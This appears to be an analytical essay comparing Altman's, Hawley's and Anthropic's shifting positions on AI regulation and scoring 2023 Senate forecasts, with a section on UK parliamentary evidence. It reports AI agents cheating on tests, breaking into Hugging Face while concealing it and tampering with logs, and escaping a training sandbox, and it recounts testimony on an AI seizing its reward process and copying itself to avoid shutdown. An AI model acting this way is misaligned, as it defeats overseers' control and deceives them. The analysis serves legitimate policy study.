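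It is useful to ask why somebody moved only after that. A person who has changed their mind should be able to give a reason and should hold the new view in front of audiences that dislike it. If the person was merely asked different questions, comparing the wording should remove the conflict. If commercial interest explains the change, the person's positions should follow the company's needs. If a new government explains it, other witnesses should move at about the same time. If new evidence explains it, the evidence should come before the change, and the person will probably mention it. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and for a company head they often predict the same change.

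### Altman's two hearings

The best evidence of Altman's position in 2023 is his answer to Kennedy, who asked what he would do if he were king for a day. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's print, Altman's first choice was a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", with independent audits. Kennedy had suggested none of this. Altman had also agreed with Graham that AI tools should need a licence, but that answer is weaker evidence because Graham supplied the wording.

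The Senate Commerce Committee's official print, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), records the 2025 exchange verbatim. Cruz, the chairman, said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, then asked how much it would harm America's chances in the AI race to follow the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He added that he was "nervous about standards being set too early", although he was content for a government body to adopt standards once the industry had worked them out.

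Schatz objected that nobody was proposing European-style preapproval and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works".

Graham and Cruz both asked Altman leading questions, and he agreed with both senators, so it is fairer to compare what he volunteered. Even on that basis, his position changed a lot. In 2023 he proposed a licence, compulsory tests and audits, while in 2025 he proposed standards that the industry would work out first, and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

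Altman reversed his advice to Congress, although his two answers could both be true. A licence to develop a model, with tests it must pass before release, is a form of prior approval. But Altman could reply that Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general, whereas his own would have covered only the most capable systems. He had told Hirono in 2023 that licensing was not for the models of the day. He didn't draw that distinction for Cruz, or for Schatz, who gave him an easy opportunity. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he also called AGI "a weakly defined term", which is a problem for a licence meant to apply as AI approaches AGI.

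Secondhand accounts make the reversal look larger. According to a summary above Lima-Strong's rush transcript, Altman rejected proposals that would require developers "to vet their systems". But Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can test its own model without that. In thezvi's satirical script, Altman says it would be terrible if the government tried to set standards. The script omits that he was willing to have a government body adopt them later.

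Cantwell asked all four witnesses about standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), posted by her staff, gives her question as whether "we need NIST [to support development of] standards". The staff added the words in brackets. Without them, Altman could have been answering a question about whether NIST should write the standards itself. Readers can check the wording he heard in the video.

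Altman used the word "safety" six times in his 2023 opening statement and not at all in his 2025 one. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, noticed the same contrast across his full testimony. But in 2025 Altman told senators that his written testimony covered the basics, then improvised a story about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis. The omission is therefore weaker evidence that his position changed than it would be in a prepared speech.

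### Two posts, three and a half years apart

Altman declined Hawley's invitation and did not testify in autumn 2026. His November 2026 proposal is a company post, and the closest match from 2023 is another company post, which he published six days after his first hearing.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit the annual growth of AI capability. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, to inspect any effort above a certain threshold. Companies working below it, they wrote, should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They gave existential risk as the reason for acting in advance, a reason Altman had not given in his Senate testimony that month.

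On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a short commentary with the same title, quotes its two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

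| Date and setting | What Altman would restrict | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023, Senate | Developing or releasing models above a capability threshold | A US licensing agency |
| 22 May 2023, post | Yearly growth in capability; large efforts without inspection | An international authority |
| 8 May 2025, Senate | Nothing specific | A government body could adopt the industry's standards |
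| 30 November 2026, post | How far superintelligence exceeds people | Not stated |

The two posts are more alike than the two hearings are, but their rules differ. Suppose the 2023 limit had allowed capability to double every year, by whatever measure. After five years AI would be 32 times as capable, whether or not anyone had learned to control it. The 2026 rule would hold AI at a threshold until the safeguards were ready, which might take one year or twenty.

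The later rule is therefore stricter as written but vaguer about enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty. They did tie the first limit to people's ability to keep monitoring the models.

The 2026 proposal conflicts with Altman's wish in 2025 for regulation that "does not slow us down", because a rule that stops a developer until it has adequate safeguards will sometimes slow it down by design. The proposal doesn't directly contradict his answer to Cruz, since laboratories could agree on limits without government approval.

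### Explanations for Altman's moves

Altman explained his 2025 position by saying he had learned more about the world, and later in the hearing he gave Schmitt an example. He said OpenAI's staff had an in-joke about great new features being "not available in the EU", because models had to go through a long process there before release. Users there could end up months behind people in other countries. A person can reasonably trust governments less with AI for this reason while fearing the technology as much as before.

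Critics looked to politics and business to explain Altman's shift. thezvi's post, which quotes Peter Wildeford's comparison of the two hearings, suggests that Altman was representing his company and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The printed hearing record gives this some support. Cruz said in his opening remarks that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported the Biden administration's paternalism, and Altman, the first witness to speak, said he was "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks. Brad Smith of Microsoft also warned against "preapproval requirements". Smith had testified in September 2023, just after Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences, so comparing his two appearances would show whether his position changed at the same time as Altman's. thezvi goes too far in saying that Altman opposed "all meaningful regulation". Altman told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and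 told Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense, although he didn't name a rule he would support.

Commercial interest could explain both his support for licences in 2023 and his later opposition to them, so it doesn't help to decide which position he meant. In 2023, a licence could have kept smaller rivals out of the market. By 2025, OpenAI had become a different business. Goldman reported that half of the staff who once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer, and that nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales. By then, an approval process could delay OpenAI's own products.

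New evidence explains the move between 2025 and 2026 better than a new government does, because the president was the same. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and according to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Altman called for shared standards at the UN Security Council the same month. Politics may also have helped, since Trump's White House was asking AI executives for safety commitments by September, and the Democrats were about to take over Congress by the time of the November post.

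OpenAI presents the limits as part of a settled purpose. Altman and Brockman wrote that their belief in human empowerment was "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on it. They argued that shared rules are needed so that careful laboratories don't fall behind, and said the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost". A pause that sets a company back is better evidence of concern than a post, though outsiders can't easily tell how much this one set OpenAI back.

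Downes overstated the case in reading the two principles as a "way of saying there are no limits", because a threshold would bind once somebody set it, though until then no laboratory can break the rule. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, thought Altman's concern fit for a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, because Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. Altman's post appeared hours after Amodei had called for a "speed limit" on AI development, but it was probably not just a reply, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea the week before.

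Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had offered senators a way to check such promises. If companies were really slowing down, he said, the trend lines of their progress towards automated AI research would "bend downwards". OpenAI's stated plans did not suggest a slowdown. On 21 September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards but also listed "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals. OpenAI said it would use the system to work on alignment and look for ways to keep people involved in self-improvement. Outsiders would need figures on the company's research to apply Kokotajlo's test.

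On this evidence, Altman's published view of the long-term danger changed less than his advice to Congress. He argued for limits on the most powerful systems in both posts. In 2025 he stopped calling for an American agency that could refuse his own company a licence, and by the end of 2026 he had not clearly called for one again.

### Hawley, from the atom bomb to rogue agents

Comparing Hawley's positions over time differs from comparing a witness's, because lawmakers ask questions, sponsor bills and choose hearing topics, and some of these acts reveal more about a lawmaker's position than others.

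He opened in May 2023 by asking whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or "more like the atom bomb", whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said he didn't know. He was therefore considering terrible consequences before any witness spoke, but the comparison doesn't show that he feared machines with aims of their own. People decide when to drop a bomb, and he went on to worry about technology serving "the power of the few".

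In July 2023 he listed his priorities for legislation as workers, children, consumers and national security. This is good evidence of what he wanted Congress to work on first. The absence of loss of control from the list is poor evidence that he had considered catastrophe and dismissed it, since he may have had fears he didn't list as priorities, and national security could cover many risks.

In May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley preferred lawsuits to agencies, but by September he and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed a licensing scheme. Hawley may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have accepted licensing to work with Blumenthal. We can't tell which from a joint proposal, because each sponsor accepts terms he wouldn't have written alone.

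The two senators went further on 29 September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from releasing a system otherwise. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would also help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence or escape human control. The bill is weaker than the licence Altman had wanted in 2023 because it does not itself set a standard that a model must meet before release.

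Hawley publicly accepted that loss of control was a serious enough possibility to test for when he introduced the bill. The bill also covers damage to labour markets, so it doesn't show that he ranked loss of control above other harms. Sponsoring it also commits him to little, since most bills never get a vote, and a vote against his party's leaders would reveal more about his position. Still, he introduced it less than five months after Cruz, a fellow Republican, had called even supposedly benign regulation a threat to innovation, so the change of government evidently didn't push every Republican in the same direction.

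A year later he chaired the hearing on rogue AI agents. Kokotajlo, who testified there, identified the panel as the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. AI is not an obvious subject for that subcommittee, so he probably sought it out, and chairing it is better evidence of his interest than attending Blumenthal's hearings. But the hearing came two months after the Hugging Face breach, and he said there that he was unsure AI would go as far as extinction.

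There is little sign that Hawley fundamentally changed his position. In 2023 he distrusted the large technology companies and wanted people to be able to sue them, and he still held both views in 2026. By then, his list of harms had grown to include systems acting against their makers' wishes. He may believe in that danger more than he did, or he may see it as another good reason to hold the same companies liable. A speech in which he accepted a remedy he disliked, because liability would come too late, would be strong evidence that his belief in the danger had grown.

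### Anthropic's tests and its bill

Anthropic's position is harder to follow because different people stated it in different kinds of documents. In July 2023, Amodei asked senators to make new models pass safety tests before release. In June 2025, Jack Clark thought it was too early to require outside checks. By June 2026, the company wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases.

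On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

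The important difference from 2023 is that the burden of proof would move from the developer to the government. Under Amodei's testing rule, a developer had to show that its model passed before anyone could use it. Under the 2026 bill, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous and that the danger was imminent. Several witnesses expect that nobody will be able to show whether the most capable systems are safe or dangerous. The 2023 rule would keep such a model in the laboratory, while the 2026 bill would let the company sell it.

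That is a retreat on the central question, but Amodei was telling senators what a good law would do, while the company's lobbyists were drafting something that a Republican Congress might pass. A court order that can stop a release is also stronger than a company's promise. The draft is good evidence of what Anthropic would have settled for in October 2026, but weaker evidence of what it would choose if it could write the law alone.

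Amodei had meanwhile become more outspoken. In his essay of 30 November 2026 he called for a speed limit and, as Landymore reported, delayed the start of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei's written statement in 2023 had already warned of a slowdown, although his speech that year, heard alone, would make this look like a change of mind.

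## Checking forecasts made in testimony against events

Several forecasts that senators heard in 2023 have reached their deadlines. The 2024 election is over, and the two to three years that Amodei gave for AI to make biological attacks much easier ended in July 2026. These forecasts are hard to check because the witnesses wanted senators to act and seldom worded their warnings in a way that anyone could later prove wrong.

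### Fixing the forecast before looking at the outcome

Five things should be on paper before a reader looks up what happened:

1. The exact words, from the video or the official print, with the sentences on either side.
2. The date on which the witness spoke.
3. The deadline, as a calendar date. "Two to three years" from 25 July 2023 means 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026.
4. Any condition, such as "if nobody acts".
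5. What would count as true, and what evidence would show it.

A reader who already knows the outcome will be tempted to pick a definition that suits it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, avoided this by settling their questions in advance. They asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage, which is more exact than anything a witness forecast in 2023.

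Forecasts that state probability in words are the hardest to check. If a forecaster gives a number, the usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gave 20 per cent to an event that never happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave 80 per cent scores 0.64. Amodei's "substantial risk" could mean either figure, so nobody can score it this way. A single predicted event failing to happen also proves little, since events with a 20 per cent chance should fail to happen four times out of five.

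Some statements have no deadline and are better marked as unscorable than as right or wrong. Altman told senators in May 2023 that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Russell said in July that AI would end up producing most of the country's economic output "if things go as expected".

Press reports are a poor source for the wording of a forecast. *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023), a Fox News article, describes AI as possibly "just a few years away" from giving bad actors this capacity. Amodei had said two to three years, and the article's phrase is too vague to provide a usable deadline for scoring the forecast.

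| Forecast from 2023 | Deadline | What would count as true | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators and witnesses: AI disinformation will harm the 2024 election | 5 November 2024 | (a) AI fakes aimed at voters; (b) a changed result | (a) True; (b) not shown |
| Amodei: substantial risk that AI can supply all the missing steps for a biological attack, if guardrails are absent | 25 July 2025 to 25 July 2026 | People who lacked the knowledge can do the work with AI and not without it | Not shown; some guardrails in place |
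| Amodei: similar misuse "may be possible" in cyber | Same | A serious attack that used AI | True |
| Amodei: Auto-GPT is weak, but systems like it may be "a taste of the future" | None | Agents that act effectively online | True |
| Marcus: Auto-GPT may have "drastic" security consequences | None | A serious breach by agents with internet access | Partly true |
| Amodei: truly autonomous AI somewhat later than the biological risk | Vague, after July 2026 | Agents that choose their own methods for days | True on this definition, slightly early |
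| Amodei: safety tests will at least once pass an unsafe system | None | A developer clears a model that then proves unsafe | Open |
| Bengio: loss of control in as little as a few years | None | An AI system defies its makers to protect its goal | Partly true |
| Bengio: human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades | About July 2043 | AI matches people on most cognitive tasks | Open |
| Marcus: AGI in perhaps 50 years | May 2073 | AI about as capable as people at most work | Open, but looks much too long |
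| Marcus: much more self-improvement in 2 to 20 years | May 2025 to May 2043 | AI does much of the work of improving AI | Open, and looks reasonable |

### The 2024 election

The fear about the election was the most widely shared forecast of 2023. It was also among the vaguest, because nobody said how much misinformation there would have to be for it to count as correct. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's print of the May hearing, Altman calls the ability of models to manipulate and persuade "one of my areas of greatest concern". Marcus said that outsiders "will" use such systems to affect American elections. When Klobuchar's office asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, the tweet directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. She expected "all kinds of misinformation" of this sort.

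The forecast that people would use AI to deceive American voters came true in January 2024, when automated calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But senators clearly feared more than a few fakes. Hawley had spoken of "the degradation of free elections in America".

Research on the 2024 elections gives little support to that larger fear. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined known political uses of AI in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For the other half, they concluded that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. If so, company rules against election fakes can't explain much of why so little of what was feared happened either, because anyone a chatbot refused could have used older tools.

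The study is weaker evidence about Altman's particular worry, "one-on-one" interactive disinformation, because a chatbot that nudges one voter in a private conversation leaves almost no public trace, whereas a fake video that spreads widely ends up in a database. Altman also predicted that people would adapt, as they had to Photoshop, though he added that this would be "like that, but on steroids". Because he hedged in both directions, almost any outcome would be consistent with his testimony.

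### Amodei's biological forecast

Amodei gave several versions of his biological forecast on the same day, some stronger than others. In writing, he described a "substantial risk", with a condition about guardrails that he left out of his speech. He put it more strongly in reply to Blumenthal, calling the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". At the end, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July print, he told Hawley he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", which in context referred to when he wanted restraints in place. The written version is the fairest to score because he had time to choose his words.

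He was forecasting a capability, which people could have without using it, so the absence of any publicly known AI-assisted mass attack doesn't refute him. He argued in writing that certain steps depend on specialised knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". He thought later systems might supply all of it, which could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large attack.

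Events soon began to support his forecast about knowledge. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both experts and novices who had only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer.

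Laboratory work turned out differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

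The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anything from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times as high. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together put the most likely benefit at about 1.4 times. But the models frequently gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, which is direct evidence against the claim that AI could supply "all" the missing pieces. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

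Many others, like Amodei, expected more. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed before the results came out gave a median forecast of 27% success with AI and 12% without. The 17 virologists among them were the least accurate, forecasting 40% and 30%. People with a record of accurate forecasting in other fields came closest, at 16% and 8%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

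The trial ran from late June to late August 2025, so it is a good test of Amodei's "two years". It does not test "three" well, because developers released much stronger models in the following year. It also tested novices, and people with partial training may gain more. Anthropic's own tests suggest this. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company reported that biologists with doctorates planned significantly better with AI than with the internet alone, although reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. Planning on paper is also quite different from working at a bench, as the 2025 trial showed.

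The forecast therefore looks right about how fast AI would gain expert knowledge, but it seems to have overestimated how soon that knowledge would let people do what it predicted. Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026, or with people who already have some training, could change this conclusion.

### When a warning has a condition

Amodei's written forecast applied only without suitable guardrails, and developers did put some guardrails in place. In 2023 Anthropic had already trained its model to be less willing to answer harmful requests and had built systems to detect users who broke its rules. By 2025 developers also used safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for danger.

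Other protections were still missing. According to the Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by July 2026 researchers and the heads of several AI companies had signed an open letter asking the federal government to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. Ossoff opened an inquiry with the White House science office. In 2023, he had pressed Altman into naming biological agents as a reason to license a model.

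It is therefore unclear whether the condition was met. One response is to treat the forecast as void if anyone took precautions. This is fair to the witness but rather generous, because somebody nearly always takes some precaution, so a warning that ends in "unless we act" would almost never be judged wrong.

A better approach is to look for cases where nobody took the precaution. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse unless the city repairs it, and the city repairs it. We can't tell from that bridge whether the engineer was right, but we might learn a lot from similar bridges that nobody repaired.

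The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes close to testing the forecast without safeguards. The AI group used models with the safety classifiers switched off and still didn't complete the work more often than the group without AI. So classifiers probably weren't what kept novices from succeeding in mid-2025. They may have mattered more for skilled users, or for the stronger models that followed.

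Open-weight models offer another comparison, because users can cheaply retrain them to remove the safeguards, as Bengio told senators in 2023. If safeguards had been all that prevented a biological attack, the first attacks should have come from people using these models. No such attack is publicly known. But open models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones, and very few people want to carry out an attack, so the lack of a known attack is only modest evidence that something besides safeguards has prevented one.

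A warning that harm will occur unless a precaution is taken was wrong if nobody took the precaution and the harm didn't occur, or if good evidence shows that the harm wouldn't have occurred even without the precaution. It doesn't count as an error if the precaution plausibly worked, but anyone who claims that a warning prevented harm should have to show how. Gaudette's account of the water utility in Monterrey is a good model because it identifies the precaution that stopped the attacker. For biology, the equivalent would be a developer's records of dangerous requests that its systems blocked, with an outside expert's view of how far those users would otherwise have got. Companies have good reasons not to publish such records in detail, but they could show them to a committee in private.

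A warning can also be sensible even if the event it describes is unlikely. The forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% before they saw the trial results and 0.2% afterwards. Someone who accepts those figures expects no such outbreak in 2028 but may still want DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

### Auto-GPT and the agents of 2026

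In July 2023, Blumenthal asked Amodei about Auto-GPT, open-source software that turned a chatbot into a crude agent by letting it take actions on the internet. Amodei replied that such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet" and that he did not see a particularly high danger from them. He said they showed where the technology was going, and that "where we're going is quite concerning to me".

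Amodei was right that Auto-GPT was weak and right about the direction in which AI agents were heading. Three years after his testimony, OpenAI's agents cheated on a test and broke into Hugging Face, and in September 2026 another OpenAI agent escaped a training sandbox. His forecast was hard to get wrong because he said "may" and gave no date, but events have supported it better than his far more famous remark about biology.

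Marcus had been more alarmed in May. "Auto-GPT frightens me," he told Hirono, because it gave a model access to source code and the internet, with "potential, let's say, cybersecurity risks". The Hugging Face agents used much the same combination. Marcus expected criminals to exploit it, but the agents in 2026 were OpenAI's, and no criminal was directing them. He also wanted an outside agency to check such products for cybersecurity problems before companies released them. A check at release would have come too late for this breach, which happened during testing.

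Timing is harder to judge because Amodei didn't define autonomy. He said truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, though perhaps not much more, and the breach came almost exactly three years after he spoke. If autonomy means that agents choose their own methods for days without direction, they arrived slightly sooner than he expected. If it means that a system sets its own aims or survives without its developer, the breach doesn't qualify, because people had launched the agents and given them the tests.

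On the looser definition, the dangers also arrived in a different order from the one Amodei gave, which put biological misuse before loss of control. By autumn 2026, senators were questioning witnesses about agents that had got out of control, while the biological capability remained unproven. A legislature that strictly followed his timetable would have prepared for the wrong risk first, although the tests he proposed covered both.

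Bengio described a more specific version of loss of control, in which an AI system resists being switched off, and wrote that it could emerge "in as little as a few years". Press accounts of the Hugging Face hearing describe concealment and interference with logs, but no agent resisting a shutdown, so they have not confirmed that scenario so far. The cheating does support his comparison between an AI system's goal and a contract with loopholes, since agents that cheat to pass a test are exploiting a loophole.

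Amodei also expected people to misuse AI for hacking. A little over two years after he testified, his own company, Anthropic, disclosed that a Chinese espionage campaign had used its model. He had written only that such misuse "may be possible", so the forecast was easy to get right.

He also told Blumenthal that developers would test a system, think it was safe and then find that it wasn't, saying "probably it will happen, at least once." The Hugging Face breach is similar but does not confirm this forecast, because those agents misbehaved during a test, before anyone had passed them as safe. The forecast would be confirmed if a developer cleared a model and later had to restrict or withdraw it because of a danger the tests had missed.

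### Human-level AI and the 50-year guess

In his written testimony, Bengio defined human-level AI as "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks" and thought it plausible within "a few years to a couple of decades", which runs to about 2043. This forecast is easier to check against events than his spoken version, "within a few years or decades", which has no upper limit.

Bengio's new range is wide, but it does rule out some outcomes. He wrote that he had previously expected human-level AI in between a few decades and a century. If it arrives in 2030, his new range will have been right and his old one wrong. He also attributed the new range to Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, but that sentence is not a fair basis for scoring LeCun, who gave his own testimony to another Senate committee two months later.

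It is hard to say how close AI had come to Bengio's definition by December 2026, mainly because he gave no list of cognitive tasks in 2023 that would have settled the question. According to Kokotajlo, AI was writing almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, a large share of the work of highly paid people. Someone who counts only tasks done at a computer will judge AI to have been much closer to the definition than someone who also counts running a project for a year.

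Marcus offered his figure in passing, with the words "maybe let's say it's 50 years". It reflects his view, since he had just said more firmly that "we're not that close", but it would be unfair to treat it as a considered estimate. Events could prove it wrong at any time but can't prove it right before 2073.

Judging by events up to 2026, Marcus's timeline for general intelligence looks much too long. In the same answer, he predicted that in 20 years people would laugh at the AI of 2023 because it "couldn't really do planning" and its reasoning was limited. Within a little over three years, hundreds of agents were coordinating to break into a company. When Blumenthal asked later in the hearing about systems that improve themselves, Marcus said that much more self-improvement "could happen in 2 years, it could happen in 20 years", which has held up far better. The two forecasts are also hard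 to reconcile, because if AI could greatly improve itself by 2043 at the latest, it would be odd for general intelligence to take another 30 years.

In 2026, Kokotajlo told senators there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. This forecast gives a probability and a date, which the 2023 forecasts lacked, but it has not yet resolved. A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the outcome won't change his score. It will affect the scores of people who disagreed with him. Someone who said 5% will score 0.0025, where lower is better, if AI research is still not fully automated at the end of 2028, and about 0.9 if it is.

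## Reading UK parliamentary evidence on AI risk

Members of a British select committee have no fixed turns of five or seven minutes, and the chair decides who speaks next, so a member who doubts an answer can usually ask about it again at once. Witnesses therefore have to explain and defend their arguments in more detail than most do in Congress. But they usually give no opening statement, so the written evidence is the best guide to which points they would have put first.

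Ministers are a partial exception, because chairs sometimes invite them to make an opening statement. In the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), the chair invited Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, to make "a short opening statement". In February 2026, another chair told Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, "the floor is yours", according to the UK Parliament transcript.

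Members have to agree the text of an inquiry's report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) gives the usual two-month deadline for the government's reply. A US hearing need not produce anything similar. A report shows what politicians from several parties could accept after hearing the evidence, but it is weaker evidence of what any one of them thought. Readers can check for dissent in the committee's formal minutes, which record any votes on the text.

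### Video, transcripts and Hansard

Parliament streams public sessions on parliamentlive.tv, and committee transcripts have a link to the video at the top. The transcripts appear quickly. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023) shows that the Commons published the transcript of its 25 January 2023 session the next day, while the official print of Altman's first hearing took at least seven months.

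The first published transcript of an oral evidence session is often uncorrected. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) carries a notice that members and witnesses have not yet had the chance to correct the record and have 14 days to do so. Anyone who quotes such a transcript should repeat that warning and check later for a corrected version.

Questions are numbered continuously through an inquiry. The Commons inquiry into AI governance began with question 1 in January 2023 and had reached question 755 by the end of the session on 8 November, when MPs questioned the government adviser Matt Clifford after the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)). Committees cite these numbers in their reports' footnotes, so readers can find the answer that a sentence is based on.

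Readers can also use the question numbers to spot a wrong date. Another transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights is headed "Wednesday 14 January 2025", but that day was a Tuesday. Its questions start at 53, and the session of 17 December 2025 ended at question 52. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026) confirms that the meeting took place in 2026.

Parliament publishes written evidence separately, with a reference code for each submission. Debates in either chamber appear in Hansard, the official report, whose editors remove repetitions and correct obvious slips but are supposed to keep everything that adds to the meaning. Other websites copy Hansard and sometimes introduce errors. For example, Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) attributes the government's first answer of 26 January 2026 to Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who was questioning the government. In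 Parallel Parliament's copy of the same exchange, also titled *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, later refers to that answer as her own.

Searching by a committee's name can also miss evidence, because committees are sometimes renamed. The Commons Science and Technology Committee added "Innovation" to its name in 2023, and the Business and Trade Committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in 2026.

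### "It could kill everyone"

The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) covers the first public session of the AI governance inquiry, held on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Greg Clark chaired the session. The first two witnesses were Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher in engineering there.

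Tracey Crouch asked Cohen about risks that AI systems pose "to their own users or to those who encounter them in everyday life", and how to mitigate them. Cohen replied that superhuman AI, which he had just defined as better than people at pretty much any task, carried a risk "of a different sort of class, which is that it could kill everyone". Crouch's question was about everyday harm, so it doesn't show that she had extinction in mind.

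Cohen then explained how it could happen. A dog trained with treats learns to do whatever earns them, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it no longer needs to obey. A bear being trained with a bag of treats would probably take the bag by force. He said developers train AI in a broadly similar way, using positive feedback. A system much more capable than people could get the most feedback by seizing control of the process that provides it. It would then use as much energy as it could to keep that control, and "that would leave us without any energy for ourselves".

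Crouch reminded Cohen that she had asked about mitigation and said, "you have implied that it can't." He answered, "No, it can."

He then said the danger came from one class of algorithms, "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". He said systems that only predict or imitate people would not behave this way, so a law could ban the dangerous designs and leave most of the economic value. The distinction was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since used language models, which start out as predictors, to build agents that work for days.

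The transcript of this answer quotes Cohen as saying "training a human to imitate AI", but the rest of his sentence, about "the human it is imitating", makes sense only if the AI is the imitator. The video would show whether Cohen misspoke or the transcript is wrong.

### How the other MPs reacted

Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI, objected that "nothing is artificial about AI and nothing is intelligent about it", referred to Cohen's "'Terminator' plot" and asked, "surely we can just pull the plug?" Cohen, who had not mentioned the film, agreed that people could pull the plug on the AI of 2023, but said a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still shut it down, and might first copy itself to a machine that nobody knew about. Metcalfe replied, "Let's not go down that rabbit hole too much", and called the scenario unrealistic.

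Metcalfe raised his doubt again with the second panel. He said the committee had heard about a future in which "the machine takes over and we are all consigned to slavery", which he did not "necessarily buy into", and then asked what regulation would prevent it. Neither Oxford witness had mentioned slavery. Cohen had described people dying because a machine had taken the resources they needed. Metcalfe expressed his doubt twice, the second time after a witness had answered it, so his remarks are good evidence of what he believed, though he still wanted regulation in case he was wrong.

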